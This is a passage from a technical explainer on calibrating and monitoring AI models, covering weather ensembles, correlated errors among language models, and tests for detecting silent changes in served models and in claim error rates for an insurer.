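The first term is the members' average distance from the truth. The second subtracts half their average distance from one another, so identical members earn no credit for spread. ECMWF trained with only two members at a time, and with so few the formula favours too little spread, because it counts each member's zero distance from itself. A corrected version leaves those zeros out, but if one of two members matches the truth exactly, the other can then take any value without penalty. Lang and colleagues used a mixture of 95% corrected score and 5% original. (Version 2 of the ensemble, which ECMWF introduced on 12 May 2026, has a different objective that scores several spatial scales.)

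The resulting spread was too large for several variables high in the atmosphere. Lang and Magnusson (2025), in *AIFS ENS becomes operational*, suspect that the borrowed starting states are the cause. ECMWF had enlarged the perturbations in those states to suit the IFS, but AIFS ENS makes smaller errors, so it probably needs smaller perturbations.

All 51 members also use the same network, so they can share the same errors. In 2026 ECMWF improved its estimate of the starting state, which made the AI forecasts worse. Clare, Hahner and colleagues report in *Implementation of AIFS v2* that errors in surface temperature rose by up to 20% in tests of version 1. The network had learned peculiarities of the old estimates, and its skill recovered only after ECMWF fine-tuned it on the new ones.

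### Coverage of AI weather ensembles

*Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction* (Asch, Rossellini and colleagues, 2026) checked three leading ensembles: AIFS ENS, Google DeepMind's GenCast, and NeuralGCM, which combines machine learning with physical equations. The range from an ensemble's 5th to its 95th percentile should contain the true value 90% of the time. For near-surface temperature and rain in 2022–2024, the ranges contained it less often in most cases. This is compatible with the excess spread that ECMWF found in AIFS ENS, which was mainly higher in the atmosphere.

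Small ensembles probably explain part of the shortfall. Asch and colleagues estimated percentiles by interpolating between members, and ran AIFS ENS with 25 members. With the default interpolation in common software, the interval from even a perfect 25-member ensemble would contain the true value only about 83% of the time, rising to about 87% with 50-odd members. Adding members would narrow the gap, but Asch and colleagues point out that this would not remove the models' own errors.

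Coverage was lower still on extreme days, defined as days when the true value exceeded the 95th percentile for that place and date. But selecting days by their outcome makes almost any forecast look worse. A forecast that gave the historical 5th-to-95th percentile range every day would be calibrated overall, yet its range would never contain the true value on days above the 95th percentile. Low coverage on such days therefore doesn't prove that a model misjudges the chance of extremes. A fairer test would select days when the model had forecast a high chance of an extreme value.

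Comparing models on the same events partly avoids this problem. For the winds around tropical cyclones in 2025, *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) found U-shaped histograms for GenCast and FGN, another Google DeepMind model, indicating too little spread in their ensembles. On the same storms, the physical model, the IFS, had a dome-shaped histogram, indicating too much spread. The paper also shows how errors in the reference data can look like errors in an ensemble. On earlier storms, the IFS winds appeared too strong, probably because the reconstruction of past weather used as the truth underestimates peak winds.

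The direction of the error also varies by quantity. *U-Cast* (2026) presents an AI model whose forecasts have too little spread for air pressure and surface wind but about as much as the IFS for surface temperature. Too little spread doesn't imply that the physical model is better, since *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (2026) reports that the AI models are better for record heat.

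Asch and colleagues corrected the ranges with Gibbs and Candès's adaptive rule, which they ran separately for each place, variable and forecast length. Overall coverage was almost exactly on target, and the CRPS barely changed. Coverage improved on days of extreme heat but remained below the target, and it improved only slightly on days of extreme rain. The outcome of a five-day forecast is known after five days, so the rule could adapt far sooner than in the insurer's case, where outcomes take 30 days.

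These tests check one place at a time. If each of two towns has a 10% chance of flooding, the chance that both flood could be anything from zero to 10%, and an insurer with customers in both needs to know which. In *Do AI Forecast Ensembles Sample the Correct Conditional Distribution?*, Howard and Barnes (2026) trained a model to forecast sea level at eight tide gauges on the US East Coast. Its forecasts beat random draws from past years at individual gauges, but they captured how sea levels vary together across gauges less well than those draws did, at every forecast length from two to twelve weeks.

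In a simplified artificial atmosphere, Howard and Barnes found that the gap persisted even with the equivalent of 170 years of training data. The gap was much smaller in an ensemble run from the system's own equations. This comparison favours physics more than a test on real weather would, because no weather service has the atmosphere's exact equations. Results from a small research model also don't show how badly large operational models do, but they do show that good scores at each location can hide the problem, because the CRPS scores one location at a time.

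### Ensembles of neural networks

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2017), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, trained the same network several times from different random starting weights and averaged the predicted probabilities. The trained networks tend to agree on cases like the training data and disagree on unfamiliar ones, so the average is less confident on unfamiliar cases.

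Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, compared ensembles of networks with other methods on data that differed more and more from the training set, such as increasingly blurred images. Calibration got worse for every method as the data shifted further, but generally least for ensembles, and about five networks gave most of the benefit. Good calibration on the original data was a poor predictor of calibration after the shift.

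*Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) later confirmed that such ensembles help, but found that a single larger network of similar accuracy performed about as well on shifted data, so operators may not need an ensemble. The early weather ensembles also showed that separately trained networks still have too little spread if their training objective leads every network to produce blurred forecasts, a limit that image tests had not made obvious.

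### The arithmetic of shared errors

Few operators can afford to train five large language models. They can, however, send each case to models from several providers, and how much they gain depends on how often those models make the same mistakes. If $n$ estimates have errors with variance $\sigma^2$ and every pair of errors has correlation $\rho$, the error of their average has variance

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$$

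Averaging ten estimates, each with variance $\sigma^2$ and a pairwise correlation of 0.6, gives a variance of $0.64\,\sigma^2$, the same as averaging about 1.6 independent estimates. Adding more estimates with the same correlation cannot reduce the variance below $0.6\,\sigma^2$, which is equivalent to about 1.7 independent estimates.

Voting has a similar limit. Suppose three models each decide 90% of the insurer's 1,000 daily claims correctly, and the insurer follows the majority. The middle column below assumes that the three models are always right or wrong together on 60% of claims and err independently on the rest, so their errors have a correlation of 0.6.

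| | Independent errors | Correlation 0.6 | Always err together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the majority | 97.2% | 92.9% | 90% |
| Claims on which the models disagree | 270 | 108 | 0 |
| Majority errors on those claims | 27 | 11 | 0 |
| Errors on unanimous claims | 1 | 60 | 100 |

If the models' errors are independent, a unanimous decision is almost always right, and staff could catch nearly every error by reviewing only the disputed claims. With a correlation of 0.6, they would review 108 claims and still miss 60 errors. Voting can even produce more errors than a single model. If each pair of three models is wrong together on a separate 5% of claims, each model is wrong on 10% of claims, but the majority is wrong on 15%.

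### Whether language models make the same errors

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. They used the answers of several hundred models from two public leaderboards. On the Helm leaderboard, the models chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On HuggingFace's leaderboard, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

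Models from the same company, or with the same underlying architecture, made more similar mistakes. So did more accurate models, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for those factors. Their regression for Helm implies that two models of average accuracy from different companies share a wrong answer about 60% of the time, and two models one standard deviation above average about 74%. On HuggingFace the corresponding rise is only from about 40% to 45%. Using a measure that takes the models' probabilities into account, Goel and colleagues (2025) also found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

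Some of this similarity could come from faulty answer keys. If the key is wrong, strong models that all give the true answer are counted as making the same mistake, and such questions make up a larger share of a strong model's apparent errors. The measure is also of little use to the insurer for approve-or-refuse decisions, because two models that are both wrong on a yes-or-no question necessarily agree. The insurer needs to know how often both are wrong. Two models with 90% accuracy would both be wrong on 1% of claims if their errors were independent, and on 6.4% if their errors had a correlation of 0.6. With that correlation, the models would disagree on only 36% of the claims the first model got wrong.

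Newer results support this. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, partly because of shared errors and partly because an equal vote lets weaker models outvote the best one. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but if the questions have four options, 15 models guessing at random would include a right answer 98.7% of the time. The 98.4% figure is therefore little evidence for the paper's conclusion that the group collectively "knows" the answer.

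*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) examined forecasts of real events by versions of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. Over 568 questions, the models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, so the three are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. The paper cites earlier work that puts the correlation among human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3, which would make three people equivalent to about two. The contrast may be somewhat exaggerated. If an error is the stated probability minus the outcome, it includes the chance in the outcome, which is the same for everyone forecasting that event. Two excellent forecasters who both give a fair coin a 50% chance of heads have perfectly correlated errors. A fair comparison would need people and models to answer the same questions.

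Shared errors also make a model less useful as a judge of another. Kim and colleagues found that judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same provider, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same one. Shared errors can also have effects beyond a single operator. In their simulation with real résumés, 20 firms each picked a language model at random and interviewed the applicants it ranked in the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the firms' interview decisions had been independent.

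### Averaging probabilities

Averaging several models' calibrated probabilities generally gives an underconfident forecast, because each model leaves out evidence that another has used. Suppose half of a set of suspicious claims are valid. One model uses the photographs and another uses the invoices, and their evidence is independent given whether the claim is valid. If both models give a claim an 80% chance of being valid, each model's evidence multiplies the odds by 4. Together the evidence multiplies them by 16, so the true chance is 94%, while the average is still 80%.

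Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, proved that this happens whenever calibrated forecasts differ. The reason is visible in the variances. If $p_i$ is calibrated, its covariance with the outcome equals its own variance. The covariance of the average $\bar p$ with the outcome is therefore the average of the individual variances, and averaging forecasts that differ always produces a smaller variance than that:

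$$\text{Cov}(\bar p,y)=\frac1n\sum_i\text{Var}(p_i)>\text{Var}(\bar p)$$

Outcomes therefore move by more than one point, on average, for each point the average forecast moves (1.47 points in the example).

Forecasters correct this by extremizing, which means moving the average away from 50%. A common method is to average the log-odds and multiply the result by a number above 1. The right multiplier for the two claims models is 2, because their evidence doesn't overlap. For two models with exactly the same evidence, it would be 1, because the second model adds nothing. Language models trained on much the same text and given the same claim file are probably closer to this case.

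Moving the averaged forecast away from 50% is right only when the base rate is near 50%. Suppose 90% of claims are valid and both models give a claim an 80% chance of being valid. Each forecast is below the base rate, so it reflects evidence against the claim, and together they imply a probability of 64%. Doubling the log-odds would give 94%, which is 30 points too high. Platt scaling on the averaged log-odds, with a multiplier of 2 and a shift of −2.2, gives the correct 64%.

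Extremizing also does harm if the individual models are overconfident, as the chat models that Michael and colleagues tested were on most question sets, because it restores overconfidence that averaging had removed. An operator can't tell in advance whether the average will still be overconfident or will be too cautious. Rahaman and Thiery (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, found that combining networks first and then correcting the combined probability worked better than correcting each network separately. The insurer can likewise average its models first and then use its labelled claims to correct the result. The fitted multiplier will show whether the average needed to move away from the base rate or towards it.

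### An ensemble or one better model

Extra ensemble members take ECMWF little computing time. Lang and colleagues report that one 15-day forecast at AIFS's finer resolution takes about four minutes on a single graphics processor, and members can run in parallel. But an ensemble doesn't always beat a single run. *Suitable Measures for the Potential Operational Utility of AI NWP Rainfall Forecasts* (2026) compared rainfall forecasts for Africa and estimated how well each model would do if optimally calibrated. GraphCast, which produces one forecast at a time, had skill comparable to the FGN ensemble's, though FGN was significantly better further ahead, where small initial errors have had time to grow.

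The insurer would pay roughly three times as much to send each claim to three similarly priced models. If the models' errors had a correlation of 0.6, this would reduce its daily errors from 100 to about 71, while one model with 95% accuracy would make 50. A better single model is worth buying first if it costs less than the three together. If no better model is available, the insurer can test the candidates on a month of claims whose outcomes it knows and count how many of its current model's errors each one repeats. A slightly less accurate model that makes different mistakes may provide a better second opinion than the second-ranked model on a leaderboard.

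## Detecting changes in the model being served

The insurer's recalibration curve and conformal threshold each apply to one model. If the insurer rents that model, the provider can change the weights, number format, hardware or system prompt (standing instructions that precede every request) without changing the model's name. The insurer's corrections may then no longer fit. Outcome labels would reveal the problem after 30 days. Several tests can detect a change sooner, though most can't show whether it matters.

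### Lost ability or changed habits

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. They first asked both versions whether each of 500 numbers was prime. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported that the March version was right 97.6% of the time and the June version 2.4%.

However, all 500 numbers in the original test were prime. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) also tried 500 composite numbers in their reply, *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* The March version called almost every number prime, and the June version called almost every number composite. This change looked like a collapse in ability because the original test contained only primes.

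Chen and colleagues then revised their test to include 500 composites. The March version scored 84.0% and the June version, which called about 99% of the numbers composite, scored 51.1%. This drop doesn't necessarily show a loss of ability, because a program that looked only at the last digit could match the March score. Chen and colleagues chose the new composites at random between 1,000 and 20,000, where about two-thirds of composites end in an even digit or a 5. A program that called those numbers composite and all others prime would score about 84%. Narayanan and Kapoor had left out numbers with small factors for this reason. Chen and colleagues also checked the March version's written reasoning in eight answers and found the logic mostly sound, while Narayanan and Kapoor noted that the model listed the divisors to try without dividing by them.

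The June version had also stopped writing out its reasoning, although it was prompted to do so. Its average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4. On another task, counting numbers with a certain digit property, accuracy fell from 83.6% to 35.2%. Without a prompt for step-by-step reasoning, the two versions scored 27% and 32%, so the missing steps explain most of the drop.

A change in output format can still break a product. The June version added extra text around its code, so software that ran the output directly would have failed even if the code was correct.

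An insurer that tested a model only on valid claims could repeat the mistake made in the original prime test. It should test the model on both valid and invalid claims, score the two groups separately, and compare the results with those of a crude rule, such as approving every small claim. It should also count answers its software can't read separately from wrong decisions.

### What a model name guarantees

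Chen and colleagues compared two openly dated model versions, so their results don't show that a provider secretly changed a model. Many providers offer dated names that are supposed to keep referring to the same model. OpenAI has also returned a code called `system_fingerprint` with each response, and says the code identifies the configuration that produced the response.

Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, collected 69,600 of these codes over two months by sending the same prompt to six OpenAI model names. The steadiest name, a dated GPT-4o version, returned 37 different codes, and the undated name GPT-4.1 returned 223. No single code accounted for more than 18.8% of any name's responses. OpenAI doesn't document exactly what the code covers and now marks it as deprecated. The codes show that something in the serving system varies,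 but not that the weights or the answers changed.

Ristea and Mavroudis suggest that providers could run models on secure hardware that signs each response to prove exactly which weights and software produced it. This would need the provider's cooperation and equipment that isn't in place at commercial scale. Until providers adopt such a system, operators have to infer changes from the model's outputs.

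### Log-probability tracking

The cheapest such test comes from Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*. It relies on the fact that most changes to a model slightly alter its token probabilities on every prompt, so even a meaningless prompt will do:

1. Send the letter "x", ask for one token of output, and record the logarithms of the probabilities that the provider returns for the likeliest tokens.
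2. Repeat this to collect, say, ten responses from an earlier period and ten from a later one.
3. If a token is missing from one response's list, give it the lowest value in that list.
4. Average each token's log probability within each period, and take the mean absolute difference across all $m$ tokens:

$$S=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left|\bar a_i^{\text{earlier}}-\bar a_i^{\text{later}}\right|$$

5. Shuffle the 20 responses, split them at random into two groups of ten, and recompute $S$. Do this many times. The p-value is the share of random splits that give an $S$ at least as large as the real one.

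Suppose three tokens have average log probabilities of −0.5, −1.6 and −2.9 in the earlier period and −0.7, −1.3 and −3.0 in the later one. The absolute differences are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1, so $S$ is 0.2. Batching normally causes some variation, which the shuffled splits also contain. If only 1% of those splits give an $S$ of at least 0.2, the model has probably changed.

Chauvin and colleagues tested the method on five open models of up to 8 billion parameters. They made 58 altered copies of each by training it further, deleting weights or adding random noise. The AUC in the table is the chance that an altered copy produces a larger difference from the original than the original does from itself. The alternatives are comparing 50-token answers to 25 prompts and measuring accuracy on 100 algebra questions.

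| Method | Requests per hour | AUC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 1 | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Comparing 50-token answers | 25 | 0.670 | $146 |
| Scoring algebra questions | 100 | 0.878 | $332 |

The confidence intervals for log-probability tracking and the algebra questions overlap, so the clear advantage of log-probability tracking is its lower price. The costs assume GPT-4.1's prices and one round of requests an hour, so collecting ten new samples takes ten hours.

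An operator who ran the test every hour and raised an alarm whenever the p-value was below 5% would get about 440 false alarms a year from a model that never changed. Chauvin and colleagues used a much stricter rule in their field study. They compared each set of 24 hourly responses with the next 24 and flagged a change only if $S$ was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An $S$ of 1.0 means that token probabilities typically moved by a factor of about 2.7. In the laboratory the method could detect a single step of further training, but the field rule would probably not have flagged a change that small.

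The researchers monitored 189 endpoints, the addresses at which providers serve particular models, for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints, nearly all of which served open models. They inferred these changes from token probabilities and had no independent record to check them against. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two didn't answer and two declined to give details, though one of those, Nebius AI, said it makes changes regularly. At least one flagged change looked superficial, because the tokens' names changed while their probabilities stayed the same.

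The study flagged no changes at 19 OpenAI endpoints. One of them served a dated GPT-4o version that returned 129 different codes when Ristea and Mavroudis tested it a few months later. The two tests covered different periods, and the study used a strict rule for flagging changes, but the contrast suggests that a new code often comes with little change in the output.

The insurer can use log-probability tracking only if its provider returns log probabilities. On OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, 164 of the 710 endpoints that responded (23%) returned them. A provider that wanted to hide a change could also recognise the repeated "x" and return old values.

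### Tests that need only the text

The comparison of 50-token answers in the table is a method from Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*. An operator collects about ten answers to each of 25 prompts from a trusted copy of the model and from the endpoint. For each pair of answers to the same prompt, the test counts the positions at which both have the same token. With $A$ as the average count, it computes

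$$D=A_{\text{trusted, trusted}}+A_{\text{endpoint, endpoint}}-2A_{\text{trusted, endpoint}}$$

If both sources run the same model, answers from different sources match as often as answers from the same source, and $D$ is close to zero. In simulations, the test detected changes such as compressed number formats and further training with a median probability of 77.4%. Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models in summer 2024 and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta published.

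*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports much weaker results. For smaller models with compressed weights, the test's detection rate stayed below 20%. The paper also found large differences between runs of the same model, which it attributes to different serving software. The insurer can avoid part of this problem by using the endpoint's own earlier answers as the reference, but a harmless software update could still trigger an alarm.

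Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) present a cheaper text-only test in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*. It uses the near-ties between tokens that make answers vary at temperature zero. They send many one-token prompts three times each and keep those that get more than one answer. On these "border inputs", the two most likely tokens are almost exactly tied, so even a tiny change in the model tends to break the tie and make one answer disappear. They sample each border input 50 times as a reference, and later send five of the border inputs three times each to see whether the mix of answers has changed.

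Three answers per prompt are enough because the test combines results from five prompts. If two tokens are equally likely, an unchanged model gives the same answer all three times on 25% of prompts, but it does this on all five prompts only about once in 1,000 tests.

The method reached an AUC of 0.90 on altered copies of nine open models at a cost of $2.20 a year, compared with 0.61 for the best text-only alternative at the same cost. The search found border inputs on up to 78% of 131 fairly cheap commercial endpoints. In a separate trial, Chauvin and colleagues monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of them, in which the provider redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters.

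The method needs the lowest temperature setting, so it doesn't suit models that reject non-default temperatures, such as Claude Opus 5. A deterministic server would have no border inputs, but the insurer could repeat a few prompts at temperature zero and check for any difference in the outputs.

### Whether a change matters

A sensitive detector can raise an alarm over a software update that changes no claim decisions. Gao and colleagues found that their measure of difference was only moderately related to accuracy on a coding test ($R^2=0.392$). Some pairs of endpoints gave very different answers but were about equally accurate, often because both were nearly always wrong.

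The choice of score also affects which changes trigger an alarm. *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) distinguishes classifier scores, which test which model wrote a text, from likelihood scores, which test the exact serving configuration. With one classifier score, harmless changes such as a new temperature or a more compact number format trigger the alarm in at most 14% of cases. An insurer that only wants to know whether its provider has swapped the model might prefer a classifier score. An insurer that relies on conformal sets also needs to know when the number format changes, since Doula and Mühlhäuser found that such settings can affect coverage.

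The insurer needs a fixed set of test prompts with known answers to find out whether a change has made decisions worse. It could resubmit 400 settled claims, half valid and half invalid, every week and after every alarm. Because the claims stay the same, a drop in accuracy can't come from a change in the mix of incoming claims. The insurer should also compute the Brier score, since the model's stated probabilities could change even if its decisions don't.

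The insurer should compare the two runs claim by claim. At 90% accuracy, the difference in accuracy between two separate sets of 400 claims has a standard error of 2.1 points. If the same 400 claims go through twice and only 20 switch between right and wrong, the standard error is about 1.1 points. If 15 of the 20 switch from right to wrong and 5 from wrong to right, accuracy drops by 2.5 points, which is unlikely to be chance. Submitting the set twice on the same day shows how many decisions switch without any change in the model.

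Cost limits how often an operator can do this. Chauvin and colleagues report that DailyBench, which tested five models four times a day, stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. They suggest running a cheap detector often and the expensive tests only after an alarm. The insurer should still run its fixed set on a schedule, because a detector can miss faults that occur in only a few requests.

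### Anthropic's three bugs in 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes how such faults went undetected for weeks inside a provider. Three bugs overlapped in August and September 2025:

- **Wrong servers.** From 5 August, the system sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for very long inputs, which gave worse answers. A routine change on 29 August sent more requests there, and the share peaked at 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used the programming tool Claude Code in this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server.
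- **Corrupted text.** From 25 August, a faulty setting occasionally gave high probabilities to very unlikely tokens. Some English answers contained Thai or Chinese characters, and some code contained obvious syntax errors.
- **Missing tokens.** A rewrite of the token-selection code exposed a compiler bug that sometimes dropped the most probable token. It affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and possibly other models.

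Anthropic doesn't say what share of requests the last two affected. Its standard tests didn't detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Engineers also had trouble connecting user complaints to a cause, because symptoms differed between hardware platforms and privacy rules limited which conversations they could read. Anthropic fixed the routing, reversed the other two changes and added a check for unexpected characters. It also developed tests that better distinguish working systems from broken ones, and said it would run quality tests continuously on the live service.

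An outside operator would have struggled to detect the routing bug in its early weeks. If 0.8% of requests went to the wrong servers at random, 24 hourly test requests would all have gone to the right servers on about four days in five. The insurer would have had about eight misrouted requests among its 1,000 daily claims, and most daily audits of 50 claims would have included none of them. Even if 16% of requests were misrouted and accuracy on those fell from 90% to 80%, overall accuracy would have dropped by only 1.6 points, which is too little to detect reliably with 400 test claims.

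The experiments in *Contagious Fingerprints* also show that partial changes are hard to detect. The test detected a different model in all sessions after eight turns when that model wrote every answer, but in only about 35% of sessions when it wrote a random quarter of them. *API-TAIL* (2026) looks for individual answers that would be unusual for the claimed model, since a harmless change of settings tends to shift all answers together. The insurer can apply a simple version of this to every output by checking for unexpected scripts, unreadable formats or sudden changes in length.

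The complaints about Claude Opus 4.6 in spring 2026 had a different cause. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces them to three changes Anthropic made to Claude Code and related products. Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning, introduced a bug that repeatedly deleted earlier reasoning, and later added an instruction to keep answers short. Weeks of testing had found no harm from that instruction, but one evaluation in a broader set later showed a 3% drop. The API was unaffected, so sending "x" to it every hour would not have detected any of these changes. The insurer should therefore run its test claims through its whole claims system, with the same stored instructions and retrieved documents as real claims.

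## Detecting changes in inputs and error rates

Resubmitting settled claims can reveal a change in the model, but the insurer has to monitor live claims to detect the effects of a hailstorm or a new gutter clause. It can compare the contents of new and earlier claims without outcome labels, but it needs those labels to track the error rate.

### Comparing new inputs with old ones

The population stability index (PSI), a standard measure in credit scoring, compares the shares of cases in each category. If category $i$ held a share $e_i$ of earlier claims and holds a share $a_i$ of today's,

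$$\text{PSI}=\sum_i (a_i-e_i)\ln\frac{a_i}{e_i}$$

When the hailstorm changes the mix from 80% car and 20% roof claims to 50% of each, the PSI is 0.42. By a common rule of thumb, values below 0.1 are stable and values above 0.25 indicate a major change. The rule doesn't account for sample size, and with ten categories and only 50 new claims, chance alone produces an average PSI of about 0.18.

For a quantity such as the amount claimed, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If 40% of earlier claims were for less than $1,000 and only 33% of today's are, the gap at that amount is 7 percentage points. When the test compares 1,000 claims with 30,000 earlier ones, a gap of about 5 points is significant at the 1% level.

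Neither method suits the text of a claim. An operator can instead turn each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compute the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). With $k$ as a measure of similarity between two embeddings, $x$ and $x'$ as earlier claims and $y$ and $y'$ as new ones,

$$\text{MMD}^2=E[k(x,x')]+E[k(y,y')]-2E[k(x,y)]$$

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is zero if old and new claims resemble each other as much as they resemble claims from their own period. Gao and colleagues' test for model changes has the same form but measures similarity by matching tokens. The MMD can detect a change in wording even when every claim type and amount stays the same, as long as the similarity measure reflects wording.

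All three statistics measure how much the inputs have changed, which can be a poor guide to how much harm the change does. Suppose a dry spell cuts roof claims from 20% to 4%. The PSI is 0.29, a "major" change, but accuracy rises from 90% to 94% because the model is more accurate on car claims. The gutter clause, by contrast, can reduce accuracy while the PSI stays at zero. Large samples make alarms about harmless changes more likely. With two months of 30,000 claims each, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test detects a gap of 1.3 percentage points, so a 5% rise in prices could set it off.

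Monitoring more features produces more false alarms. If the insurer tests 200 features daily at the 1% level, it gets two false alarms a day on average when nothing has changed. If the features are independent, it gets at least one on 87% of days. Testing each feature at the 0.005% level would keep the daily chance of any false alarm below 1%, but would also miss more real changes.

### Why an ordinary test fails when repeated

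Audits measure harm directly, but a single day's sample is small. Suppose the error rate rises from 10% to 14%. If the insurer raises an alarm when it finds ten or more errors among a day's 50 audited claims, it has a 2.5% chance of a false alarm each day before the rise and only a 15% chance of catching the rise each day after it.

Pooling all audits so far gives more data, but an ordinary test has its stated false-alarm rate only if staff run it once, at a sample size fixed in advance. If they test the pooled error rate every day at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19% after ten days and 32% after fifty. Random variation can push the measured rate past the limit on any day, and with unlimited monitoring it eventually will.

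Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, demonstrated the problem by simulating events with a 60% chance and recomputing an ordinary confidence bound as data arrived. The false-alarm rate soon passed the intended 10%. Dividing the permitted false-alarm rate among the daily tests keeps the overall rate within its limit but makes each test less likely to detect a real change. Under one division they tried, an overall limit of 5% would leave the 17th test a limit of only about 0.01%.

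### Betting on a higher error rate

Sequential tests keep their guarantee however often staff check them. One kind works like gambling. An imaginary gambler starts with $1 and bets on each audited claim that the error rate has risen to 14%. Each wrong decision multiplies her money by $0.14/0.10=1.4$, and each right one by $0.86/0.90\approx0.956$. If the error rate is still 10%, the average multiplier is

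$$0.10\times\frac{0.14}{0.10}+0.90\times\frac{0.86}{0.90}=1$$

so she can't expect to gain. Ville's inequality, a result from 1939, limits the chance that she ever reaches $c$ dollars to $1/c$. An alarm at $20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever being false, even with unlimited daily checks. Statisticians call her running total an e-process. If errors are at 14% from the start, she reaches $20 after about 370 claims, or seven to eight days.

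The gambler does badly if the rise comes late, because she loses money while nothing is wrong. After 100 days at 10%, she typically has about $e^{-36}$ dollars left. If the rate then rose to 14%, she would need another 98 days to reach $20.

CUSUM (short for cumulative sum) is a test from industrial quality control that avoids this. It adds up the logarithms of the gambler's multipliers but never lets the total fall below zero:

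$$W_t=\max(0,\;W_{t-1}+\ell_t)$$

Here $\ell_t$ is 0.3365 for a wrong decision and −0.0455 for a right one. In effect, a new gambler with $1 replaces any gambler who has fallen below that amount. With an error rate of 14%, the total rises by an average of $0.14\times0.3365-0.86\times0.0455\approx0.0080$ per claim. Reaching an alarm threshold of $\ln 1{,}000$, or 6.9, therefore takes about 860 audited claims, or 17 days at 50 claims a day.

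The price of starting afresh is a weaker guarantee. False alarms will now happen eventually, and the guarantee covers only the average gap between them, which is at least 1,000 claims, or 20 days. A higher threshold lengthens the gap but delays detection:

| Threshold | Claims needed to detect 14% | Days of audits | Guaranteed average gap | Estimated gap at exactly 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ln 100$ | 575 | 12 | 100 claims (2 days) | 10 months |
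| $\ln 1{,}000$ | 860 | 17 | 1,000 claims (20 days) | 8 years |
| $\ln 18{,}250$ | 1,225 | 25 | 18,250 claims (1 year) | 160 years |

(The detection times divide the threshold by the average rise. The floor at zero shortens the real average by about two days.)

The last column shows that the guarantee is very conservative, but those estimates assume independent errors and a normal error rate of exactly 10%. A month of audits measures that rate with a standard error of 0.8 percentage points. If the true rate is 11%, the estimated gap at the middle threshold drops from eight years to ten months, and at 12% it drops to about two months. The insurer should therefore estimate its normal error rate from several months of audits before setting a threshold.

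A larger rise in the error rate takes less time to detect. With the middle threshold, detection takes only about 220 claims if the error rate jumps to 20%. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) proves that the expected delay of another sequential test also falls as the rise in loss grows.

### Audits or outcome labels

The insurer could also run CUSUM on its outcome labels, which arrive 30 days late, 1,000 a day. After a rise to 14%, the first day of affected labels would provide the 860 claims needed to trigger an alarm, so the alarm would come on about day 31, two weeks later than with the audits.

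Outcome labels detect a small rise sooner than audits do. A CUSUM designed to detect an increase from 10% to 11% needs about 12,800 claims at the same threshold, which would take 256 days of audits but only 13 days of outcome labels after the 30-day wait. The insurer should therefore run both, using audits to detect large changes quickly and outcome labels to detect small ones.

Audits provide this early warning only if staff choose the claims at random. If they check mainly the claims with low stated confidence, they will find more errors, but the measured rate will no longer represent all claims. They can also audit extra low-confidence claims if they leave those out of the CUSUM or weight them to account for their chance of selection.

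### Alarms only for harmful changes

An operator may not want an alarm for every small rise. Podkopaev and Ramdas define a harmful shift as one that raises a chosen measure of loss, such as the error rate or Brier score, by more than a tolerance $\varepsilon$. Their test raises an alarm when

$$L_t>U+\varepsilon$$

where $U$ is an upper confidence bound on the original error rate, and $L_t$ is a lower bound on the rate in use that stays valid however often staff recompute it. In one simulation, 1,000 held-out cases put $U$ about 2.5 points above the measured rate, and the tolerance was 5 points. With the same margins, the insurer would get an alarm only after its audits showed an error rate above 17.5%. A rise from 10% to 14% would count as harmless.

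They also tested the method by feeding distorted images to a network that recognises handwritten digits. To a person, moving the digit within the image looked like the mildest distortion, but it was the only one that consistently raised the network's errors by more than the tolerance. A statistic that measures only how different the images look could easily have ranked the distortions in the wrong order.

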